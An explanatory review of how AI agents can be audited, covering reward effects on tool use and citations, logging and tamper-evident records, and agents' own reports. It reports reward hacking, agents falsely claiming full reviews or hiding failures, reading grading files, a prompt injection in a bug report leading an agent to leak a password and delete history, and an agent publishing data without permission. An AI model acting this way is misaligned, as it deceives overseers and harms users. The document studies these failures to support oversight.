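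The auditor can instead test a single decision and keep the rest of the run fixed, so that early differences don't accumulate. Zhang and colleagues do this with robots. But the refund agent may have written "the limit is 14 days" in its notes after reading the policy. If the auditor removes only the file, the note still supplies the limit and the decision stays the same. The auditor also has to change the note and anything else the agent derived from the file. Information-flow labels could identify those later texts if the software attached the labels during the run.

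Rerunning an agent also repeats its actions, so the auditor needs simulated tools that don't send real emails or pay real refunds. The simulated tools can replay results from the original run, but if the agent makes a new request after the change, they have no recorded result to return.

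## Training experiments: what rewards do to the record

An intervention test covers one version of a model, but developers keep training their models. If training for right answers makes access records less faithful, a model that passes an audit today may fail it after the next update. The best evidence comes from comparing a model before and after training, or comparing versions of the same model trained with different rewards.

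### When a reward for right answers discourages looking

Many of these experiments use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each question several times. Each attempt i gets a reward r_i, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive A_i more likely and the text of attempts with a negative A_i less likely. With an outcome-only reward, r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

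Suppose the refund agent attempts order 44119 eight times. It reads the policy in four attempts and relies on memory in the other four, and it correctly refuses the refund every time. All the rewards equal the mean, so every A_i is zero and the reward doesn't push the agent toward either reading the policy or relying on memory.

If one of the attempts that read the policy runs out of steps before it answers, the mean reward is 7/8, each correct attempt gets +0.38, and the failed one gets −2.65. The attempts that read the policy total −1.51, and the attempts from memory total +1.51. Training therefore makes reading the policy less likely, even though the policy was never misleading. If one of the attempts from memory had been wrong instead, training would have made reading the policy more likely.

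An outcome-only reward favors answering from memory, which bypasses the record, when the model's memory is usually right and looking things up adds steps that can go wrong. It favors looking things up when memory is unreliable. A penalty for tool calls shifts the balance toward memory. For each training question, for example, *LightSearcher* stores the smallest number of searches the model has used to answer correctly and penalizes any search beyond that number. If the model once guesses correctly without searching, the number drops to zero and every later search on that question is penalized.

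### How often trained agents look

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) observed such a shift in an agent that answers questions about photographs and can zoom in on parts of them. They trained it with an outcome-only reward on questions about how objects are arranged in space. Over 80 training steps, the share of attempts in which it zoomed in fell from about 20% to about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. They had excluded from the calculation any attempts that ran out of steps, so the failure in the refund example can't explain the drop. They suspect that training favors short attempts with less variable results, but say they haven't established the cause.

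An agent barred from zooming throughout reached 58.1%, so early use of the tool seems to have helped the agent that could zoom learn something it could later do without the tool. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports a similar decline in tool use by another image agent, from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. These agents can stop zooming and still see the evidence because the whole picture is always in their input, whereas a refund agent that stops opening the policy has to rely on its memory.

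In other experiments, training increased the number of calls. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes agents that made many more tool calls after reinforcement learning, often for things they already knew. Its method cut calls by 18% and raised accuracy by 1.85 points on average. Methods that reduce calls can move work out of the record. *AdaTIR* (2026) reduced calls by 22% to 98%, and its model also did better without tools, because it had learned to do the work internally. On simple arithmetic problems, its calls fell from 0.83 per problem to 0.02.

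Developers can reward tool calls directly, but this mostly produces more log entries. When Kim and colleagues added a bonus for zooming, their agent used the zoom tool in every attempt, but accuracy reached only 59.9%. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested a reward for making every call that a chemistry question required, with no penalty for extra calls. The agent made 18.3 calls per question when about three were enough, and half of them were to a tool it had already used. In 97% of attempts, it ran out of calls without giving an answer.

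A tool call can also retrieve the wrong thing. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined two image agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, whose developers had rewarded mainly right answers and the use of a cropping tool. For each question that an agent answered correctly, they asked GPT-4o whether any crop showed an object the question was about. GPT-4o found such a crop for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. An auditor who took the crops as the basis for the answers would often have been looking at the wrong part of the picture. Hou and colleagues blame the rewards, but they didn't test these agents before training. Their own agent, which was also rewarded for crops that contained useful evidence, cropped the right object much more often without losing accuracy.

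### Better answers with worse support

The clearest comparison of rewards comes from medicine. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical exam questions. The agent can search clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts. It then lists its claims, each of which should cite a search result, and gives its answer.

They first trained the model to imitate 38,000 transcripts generated by stronger models, which they had filtered for right answers and supported claims. From this starting point, they trained one version with an outcome-only reward and another with a reward that also depends on support. GPT-5.5 judged whether each claim followed from the results it cited:

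| Training | Right answers | Claims without a citation or without support | Right answers with irrelevant search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% |
| Then outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% |
| Then reward that requires support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% |

The outcome-only reward raised accuracy by 5 points and nearly doubled the share of uncited or unsupported claims. The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model, where that share rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with the outcome-only reward and fell to 4.3% with the other reward. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave almost the same figures for the smaller model, and two physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of the claims they checked.

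One question concerns a man with diabetes who has had a heart attack. The outcome-only model searches once, finds a guideline and correctly recommends metformin with empagliflozin. It adds, without a citation, that drugs in empagliflozin's class cut major cardiovascular events by 38%. The model took that figure from memory and attached it to the wrong outcome. In the trial it names, major cardiovascular events fell by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The reward checks only the recommended drugs, so the model gets full credit. The version trained to support its claims searches three times, finds the trial and correctly reports 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

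To test whether the agents use what they find, Chen and colleagues replaced all the search results with results for other questions. The last column of the table shows the accuracy under this condition. The outcome-only model still got 69.4% right, 11 points more than the version trained for support, although the two are about equally accurate with normal results. This is good evidence that the outcome-only model relies more on memory.

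The exact size of each model's drop is less certain. Chen and colleagues say they ran this test on 800 questions, but the normal accuracies they use for comparison match the full-benchmark figures, and no whole number of right answers out of 800 gives 74.56%, the unrounded outcome-only figure. The comparison between models on irrelevant results doesn't have this problem.

Chen and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when a model already knows most of the answers and the reward depends only on a short final answer. Medical exam questions meet both conditions, and so would a refund agent rewarded only for choosing between "refund" and "refuse".

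### Withholding credit for unsupported answers

The reward that brought unsupported claims down to 4.7% is

R = r_acc · 1[r_faith > 0] + 0.2 r_valid + 0.5 r_faith + 0.1 r_concise

- r_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The factor 1[r_faith > 0] works as a gate. It is 1 if r_faith is positive and 0 otherwise, so a right answer with an unsupported claim earns no credit for being right.
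- r_faith measures support. A small language model estimates how likely it is that each claim follows from the results it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, r_faith is their average. If any claim falls short or has no citation, r_faith is −0.5, so the agent can't offset one invented claim with several good ones.
- r_valid is the share of searches that returned something relevant to the query. It discourages vague searches.
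- r_concise is −T/8 for T searches, down to a minimum of −1. Without it, the agent could search a lot and attach many results to each claim in the hope that one of them fits.

Take an agent that makes three relevant searches and whose supported claims average 0.9:

| Attempt | Outcome-only reward | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 1 | 1.61 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | 1 | −0.09 |
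| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0 | 0.61 |

With the gate, a well-supported wrong answer scores higher than a right answer with one invented claim. An agent that never searches can't support any claims, so it scores at most −0.25.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. When they removed the gate but kept r_faith in the sum, 12.8% of claims were unsupported. When they removed both, 28.5% were. Removing r_valid raised the share only to 6.5%, and removing r_concise raised it only to 5.8%. Doubling the weight of r_faith lowered accuracy by about a point and made the agent hedge more.

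### A test that found almost no change

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tests whether training a model to give right answers changes which source it cites. It compares an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three search agents that other researchers trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their rewards depend on the final answer, and R-Search's rewards also depend on steps in its search.

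They used the planting test that Wallat and colleagues had applied to Command R+, this time copying four words from a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for it. Each model received five passages per question and had to give one citation per sentence. In one case, a model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

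They also added a control that the original test lacked. They measured how often a model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything in it, and subtracted this rate:

effect = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second rate is practically zero because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the models ran without randomness, so they repeated their original answers. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan swapped in a passage from an unrelated question. The models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when it contained no planted words.

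The control without planted words mattered a great deal when the passage was one the model had already cited for another sentence. In that control, the ordinary model cited the passage in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the answer already cited. With planted words, it cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which would have looked like following the planted words if any citation counted.

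These are the effects in the main version of the test:

| Question set | Ordinary model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On NQ and HAGRID, about one in seven of the ordinary model's citations moved to the planted words. Search-R1 and ReSearch didn't differ detectably from the ordinary model on any of the four sets. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

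As with Command R+, the result doesn't measure the share of all citations that are unfaithful. The test would count a citation as faithful if the model answered from memory, then looked for the best source and chose the Ledger article both times, which may well happen. The test can also be too strict. The planted passage contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and haven't checked by hand how often it happens.

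### How both results can be right

Chen and colleagues measured whether the cited text supports the claim, and Khan and Bhuyan tried to measure whether the model used that text. Training can change one without changing the other. The uncited 38% from the diabetes answer counts as a failure in the medical study, but the planting test can't assess it because there is no citation to move.

Khan and Bhuyan also threw out any answer containing a sentence that didn't have exactly one citation. This made the test cleaner, but it removed the uncited claims that Chen and colleagues count. Search-R1 broke the format in 18% of its NQ answers, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. Khan and Bhuyan think this may be because the agents had learned a different format.

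They also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same passages, because that was the only way to compare citations on equal evidence. But without search, the test couldn't show whether an agent would stop searching early and fill the gaps from memory, as the outcome-only medical agent did.

The most important difference may be what the agents wrote during training. The medical agent wrote cited claims in every training attempt, so training could directly change how it wrote them. Search-R1 and ReSearch learned to write reasoning, searches and a short answer, without a citation for each sentence. The way they cite may have stayed the same because they never practiced it in training.

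The medical study is closer to real use because its agent chose its own searches. Both versions started from the same model, so the study also isolates the effect of the reward. Khan and Bhuyan can't separate that effect from the effect of other training on search data. But the medical result comes from one research group and covers only medicine. A planting test on the three medical versions, with search turned on, would show whether their citations also became less faithful in the second sense.

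### Reasoning between searches

An agent's written reasoning should connect what it found with what it did next. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score three of these connections:

- Think-search: the reasoning explains why the agent made its next search.
- Information-think: the reasoning after a search makes proper use of what came back.
- Think-answer: the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. In practice, they check whether the words of the answer appear there.

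They then trained a version of Search-R1 with a method called VERITAS, which adds rewards for some of these connections to the reward for right answers. In the most accurate version, the only addition was a small reward for information-think, with a weight of 0.05 against 1 for a right answer. The table shows averages over seven question sets and includes a version of Search-R1 whose developers had added a reward for following the output format:

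| Measure | Search-R1 | Search-R1 with format reward | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.431 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| Think-search | 0.846 | 0.764 | 0.842 |
| Information-think | 0.608 | 0.363 | 0.697 |
| Think-answer | 0.808 | 0.150 | 0.869 |

The weakest connection in Search-R1 is between what the agent retrieved and what it wrote next, which is the connection an auditor needs most. Xu, Wu and colleagues didn't score the model before reinforcement learning, so these scores don't show that training caused the weakness.

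The format reward made the reasoning a much worse record but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The agent often started its next search without discussing the results of the last one, and it kept searching until the software forced it to answer.

The gain from VERITAS in information-think is less certain than it looks, because the same model gave the reward and scored the results. The agent may partly have learned to produce what this model scores highly. To make training affordable, Xu, Wu and colleagues had trained the model, which is smaller than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to imitate Claude's judgments. Its judgments did match a human's on 91 of 100 examples, though. Chen and colleagues used different models for the reward and the scoring.

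Xu, Wu and colleagues introduced the faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, information-think reached 0.766, but accuracy was 0.433 instead of 0.447. They describe this as the agent gaming the reward. Accuracy was still about the same as Search-R1's, so an operator who needs good records might accept the loss if an independent judge confirmed the higher information-think score. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for.

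### Rewarding support or rewarding use

The reward in the medical study depends on whether the cited text supports each claim, not on whether the agent found that text before settling on the claim. Suppose the refund agent remembers the 14-day rule, decides to refuse, and then opens the policy and cites the sentence about 14 days. The sentence fully supports the claim, so the agent gets full credit for a citation it chose after deciding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce support but not causal influence.

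The test with irrelevant search results suggests that the reward also made the agent use search results more. The agent may have learned to search first because if it commits to a remembered answer, it risks finding no support for it and losing all credit. But the test replaced all the results at once, so it gives little evidence about any single citation. The reward also checks only the claims the agent writes down. If the internal risk flag influenced the refusal and the agent never mentioned it, the reward would be the same.

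A support reward can also improve citations while making answers less correct. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that gave fixed weights to several goals, including correctness and citation quality. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, the model's citation score rose from 39.0 to 44.6 while its correctness score fell from 22.2 to 18.0. On another set, both scores improved. The gate in the medical reward doesn't rule out this tradeoff, since a wrong answer with good support still receives more than half a point.

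Developers who look only at average benchmark scores may see no reason to keep a citation reward. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes an agent that writes research reports, compared two training runs from the same starting point. The run with a citation reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks, slightly below the 61.2 averaged by the run without it.

A grader that counts citations without opening them is riskier still. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with later versions of the same models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for the base models and 56.7% for the later versions. A grader that looked only at surface features of the citations scored the later models' output higher 86% of the time, because it contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven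 cause, since the later models may just be more willing to do what a prompt asks. Settling this would require changing the reward during training.

Other rewards use intervention tests instead of support checks. *SelfCite* (2025) measures how much less likely the model's statement becomes when the cited sentences are removed, and whether it stays likely when only those sentences are kept. Together, the two measurements compare the statement's probability given the cited sentences alone with its probability given everything else.

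In the earlier example, where a policy file and a help page both give the refund agent the 14-day limit, the reward for citing sources for a refusal works as follows:

| What the agent cites | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy file | 0.95 | 0.95 | Zero |
| Policy file and help page | 0.95 | 0.30 | Positive |
| An irrelevant page | 0.30 | 0.95 | Negative |

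This reward encourages the agent to cite both sources, which gives the auditor a more complete list. But like other intervention tests, it can't show whether the agent used the file or its memory when both supply the same limit.

*CARE-3D* (2026) applies a similar idea to evidence that an agent requests about a three-dimensional scene. It replaces the returned evidence with a placeholder and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. It leaves out the reasoning that the agent wrote after seeing the evidence, because that text may already contain the conclusion. Evidence that makes more difference earns a higher reward, but a lookup earns little if the model would probably have answered correctly without it. A refund agent trained with this reward would earn little for opening a policy that confirms the 14-day rule, although the auditor needs that entry in the log.

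Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test as a penalty during training. Software would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and subtract points if the citation moved to that passage. The test takes little compute and doesn't need a second model as a judge, but they haven't tried it in training. A model could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage without citing any more faithfully, so an auditor would need a different test to check the result.

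## Field evidence: what tool-call logs record in agent software

Rewards can change how often an agent makes requests and how it describes them, but not what the surrounding software records when a request runs. What an auditor can learn from a tool-call log depends mostly on which events reach that software and which fields it keeps.

### One database query

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a log entry with eight fields for every action an agent takes. With invented values, the entry for the refund agent's lookup of order 44119 could look like this:

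| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Order lookup, number 44119 | What did the model request? |
| Policy evaluation | Rule on lookups, version 3: allowed | Which rule did the software check, and with what verdict? |
| Human approval | None | Did a person authorize the request? |
| Execution | Query for the date, total and risk flag of one order | What actually ran? |
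| Effects | Bought 20 days ago, $60, risk flag set | What came back? |
| Context provenance | Fingerprint of the refund policy; live system | What had the agent already retrieved, and where was it acting? |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent and the lookup tool | Which version of the software ran? |
| Delegation provenance | No other agent involved | Which agent, if any, passed on the task? |

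The model's request and the query that ran can differ. In this case the model asked for the order and the lookup tool added the risk flag, so an auditor wouldn't blame the model for requesting the flag. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

Many existing tools omit fields that an auditor needs, according to Nian and colleagues. Suppose the software saves only the tool's name and the time. The auditor can still check a rule that the agent must query the order database before it refuses a refund. Two other rules become undecidable:

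- The agent may open only the order that the customer asked about. Without the arguments, a lookup of order 44119 leaves the same entry as a lookup of a stranger's order.
- The agent must pass any order with a risk flag to a person. As before, the auditor can't check this without the returned data.

The returned data would also show whether the order was 20 days old. The log has to keep a copy of that data because the record may have changed by the time someone runs the query again after a complaint.

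### From log entries to a verdict

Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability, one for each part of the verdict that an auditor has to reach:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log lists a query without its arguments |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an approved email but omits an earlier version that a policy check blocked |
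| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | A field that the rule depends on is missing |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the agent that called a service but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone with access can change entries unnoticed |

They measure the first dimension with two numbers, because a log can list every action and still be of little use. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for each listed action. If an agent makes four queries and the log records the tool and time of each but not the arguments or results, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 50%.

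Their proof that one missing field can make a rule uncheckable concerns the third dimension. Let F_π be the set of fields needed to decide a rule π, and let F̂(s) be the fields that the log preserves about step s. An auditor can decide the rule only if

F_π ⊆ ∪ F̂(s)

where the union covers every step that could bear on the rule. If one necessary field is missing from all of those steps, the condition fails and the verdict is "undecidable". The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and Nian and colleagues don't consider it deep. It covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes one such as "don't disclose anything that could identify the customer".

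They support their case with three studies. In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is weak evidence about logging, because a security flaw isn't the same as a missing log entry. The count may also be too high. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when Nian and colleagues ran a later version on the assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

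The second, more useful study tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and verdict. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this delay is no reason to do without such records. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers selected and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records don't include the full chain of agents behind a request.

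The third study tested what an auditor can recover when the log is missing. Its method plants a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In texts written by groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, that share fell to 21% to 25%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Developers have to plant the signal in advance, and it shows which agent wrote a passage but not what that agent had read, so it can't recover the arguments of an unlogged query.

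Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of one deployed system.

### Making later changes detectable

Aegis chains and signs its records, but this is unusual. The observability and provenance systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues don't report any protection against later changes, so an auditor has to trust whoever holds the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues show how such protection works. It relies on a hash function, the calculation that produces the fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Their recorder works in five steps:

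1. It converts each entry e_i into a standard sequence of bytes, so that identical content always has the same fingerprint H(e_i).
2. It stores the fingerprint of the previous entry, H(e_{i−1}), inside each new entry. This links the entries into a hash chain.
3. After every 100 entries, it combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint M_t remains. This structure is a Merkle tree.
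4. It links the batch to all earlier batches by calculating R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), where ‖ means joining the two values end to end.
5. It signs a message containing R_t with a private key and publishes it on a public blockchain. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it.

If an employee changes the risk flag in entry 7 from "set" to "not set", the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. An employee who controls the whole file can correct entry 8, then entry 9, and rebuild the chain to the end. But the rebuilt batch gives a different R_t from the published one, which the employee can't alter. An auditor can check entry 7 against its batch using seven other fingerprints from the tree instead of all 100 entries.

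Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there is no later entry to check it against, but the tree detected those too. They also wrote a second, internally consistent version of the log. Only comparison with the published values detected it, and did so in all ten cases.

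The protection adds little overhead. Recording an entry took about 48 millionths of a second, and each entry needed 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Publishing the values for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 at the assumed fees. If the agent takes one action per second, the log entries for up to 100 seconds of activity are unpublished at any time, and an intruder could still rewrite those entries.

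None of this shows that the entries were true or complete when the recorder wrote them. An intruder who controls the machine can add false entries with valid fingerprints. If an event bypasses the recorder, like the unlogged email in Zhao's proof, it never enters the chain and so leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design. They suggest running the recorder on protected hardware that can prove which program is running, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

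### Inside a single tool call

Ordinary agent software leaves many events unlogged, without any attempt to hide them. Its log has one entry for each tool call, but a tool call can start a script that opens files, contacts other computers and launches more programs. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) record these events in *AgentSpy* by running an agent in an isolated virtual machine and logging its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system.

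In one test, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its log shows one step that ran a few lines of code. The system calls show that this code connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. The researchers also wrote a malicious version of the task's instructions, which told the agent to run a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's log would contain one successful command, while the system calls show the script opening a private login key and connecting to an outside server.

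Bühler and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each. On tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, read the files used for grading in 7%, and ignored the developers' guidance in 17%. An outcome-only reward would give these runs the maximum score. The monitoring didn't measurably slow the agent.

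An agent can also affect a program outside its own software. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, had an agent's script write a file and rename it. An unrelated program read the file later. They compared a trace from Langfuse, a widely used tool for logging agent software, with their own records from the kernel, the core of the operating system:

| Event | Langfuse trace | Kernel record |
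|---|---|---|
| Prompts and model calls | Yes | No |
| Programs started by the script | No | Yes |
| File reads, writes and renames | No | Yes |
| The later read, linked back to the agent | No | Yes |

The kernel record was correct in all 30 runs of each configuration, and recording slowed the computer by 0.2% to 3.5%. This was a prepared scenario with a known answer, so the result doesn't show how often real agents leave such trails. Cui and colleagues list events that their records miss, including access to files that a program maps directly into memory. A restart erases the marks that link a file to the agent.

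Kernel records also don't show why a program ran. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to supply the reason by intercepting messages between agent and model before encryption and matching them with system calls. They match by timing, which program started which, and shared names such as file paths. In one attack, a web page led an agent to send a password file to an outside server, and the tool condensed 521 events into 37. It slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. These matches are inferences, though, and could be wrong when two actions happen at nearly the same moment.

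Network records alone reveal less. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorized agents on company computers, notes that traffic analysis gives only a probability that an agent is at work and doesn't identify the program or user. It also notes that a model running on the computer itself produces no network traffic. Records from the user's machine are incomplete too, because they show only a connection to the provider when the provider runs a web search on its own servers.

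A log can record every action an agent takes without showing what caused those actions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a bug report containing hidden instructions, then sends the developer's cloud password to an outsider and deletes the project's history. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate, because the agent had permission for each one. Information-flow labels could mark those calls as possibly influenced by the bug report.

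### What agents leave out of their own reports

Most people who use agents read the summary that the agent writes when it finishes, not the logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the tool-call logs of 5,851 real programming sessions, most of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven. A language model trying to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone recovered about a fifth of the log. The results were no different for sessions that later needed human correction.

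A summary should be shorter than a log, so omission alone isn't a fault. The measure also overstates omission because it matches each statement to at most one action. It would match "I updated all ten files" to one edit and count the other nine as omitted. More worryingly, the further the agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely the summaries resembled that plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also calculated how often statements lacked support in the log, but they drew no conclusion from that rate because their automatic check proved unreliable. In a test sample, a language model judged 66 statements to be supported by the log, but a human reader found support for only 29 of them. Auditors who use a model to compare reports with logs could also accept unsupported statements.

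Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false statements more directly. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payment service, and to report how they had carried out the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it reached the agent, which is a lenient standard. The table shows results for five of the 12 models, as shares of each model's 100 runs:

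| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

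The tool calls and their results revealed every one of these gaps, which is strong evidence for keeping a log outside the model's control. However, such a log can easily be incomplete. Many of the agents delegated reading to other agents, and the software stored that activity in separate files, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect before they could count anything.

Agents can also fail to report obstacles. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks that were impossible because tools were broken or files were missing. The agents sometimes hid the problem and reported success. A log that keeps error messages would show a failed attempt to open a missing file even if the agent didn't mention it.

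Agents may also fail to notice what they have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have been made to. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. People tend to report striking failures, so this figure can't be applied to ordinary use.

Requiring an agent to cite sources can distort the record. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. An agent had found the right data on its own computer, but it uploaded the data to a public website, without permission, so that its browser tool would have an address to cite. An auditor who followed the citation would find the correct data on a page that the agent had created.

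### Legal duties and draft standards

From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require logs that should help people identify risks and monitor a system after its release. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. The requirement applies only to high-risk uses, which probably don't include a shop's refund agent.

The researchers and officials who agreed on safety priorities in Singapore in 2026 go further and recommend who should do what, though their recommendations are not binding. They want developers to build the logging and let users inspect what an agent did for them. They want companies that deploy agents to protect the logs from tampering and monitor them for signs of trouble. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the agents' records consistent.

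Engineers have begun to draft technical standards. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep separate records of the same events. The records share an identifier and are kept in a store independent of the agent. If the refund agent's log omitted a query, the order database would still have its own entry for it. This addresses the gap that hash chains leave open, but only for services that keep such records. When an agent reads a local file, there is no outside service to record it.

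The draft also distinguishes two kinds of proof. Attestation provides evidence about the software and machine that produced a record. A transparency log, which nobody can rewrite unnoticed, proves that the record existed at a certain time. An operator may use both, either or neither. The draft is a proposal without official status and was due to expire on November 19, 2026, unless renewed. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention another draft, for a common log format with a hash chain and optional signatures.

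### How much to keep and who may read it

Fingerprints and basic details take up little space. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 entries need about 51 megabytes. The contents of every page, file and database record that an agent reads can take far more, and system calls add many small events. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) explains that tools for short investigations can record every system call, while long-running systems record fewer kinds of event. An operator who needs a permanent record must therefore decide in advance what to leave out.

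A large log is easier to search when its entries are split into separate fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check in an artificial log. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned just that entry. They wrote the queries themselves and used a plain text log for comparison, so the difference may be smaller with commercial tools.

Privacy is harder to resolve, because the fields an auditor needs most are often the most sensitive. If an agent queries a customer database, a log that keeps the returned data holds a second copy of those records. For programming agents, *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) warns that logs can include private source code, passwords and unreleased features, which companies may be unwilling to send to a central log.

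Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with its own key and store the encrypted contents apart from the fingerprints. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys and can confirm that the decrypted contents match the published values. But the software derives these keys from one key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every entry. Destroying the keys makes the contents unreadable and leaves the chain intact, but it's uncertain whether this satisfies European rules on deleting personal data.

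Operators can also log less in the first place, and Nian and colleagues suggest keeping only what the rules require. For order 44119, that might be the purchase date and the risk flag, without the customer's name or address. But complaints often raise questions nobody expected. If a customer later claims that the agent refuses refunds more often in certain neighborhoods, the auditor will need the addresses that the operator did not keep.
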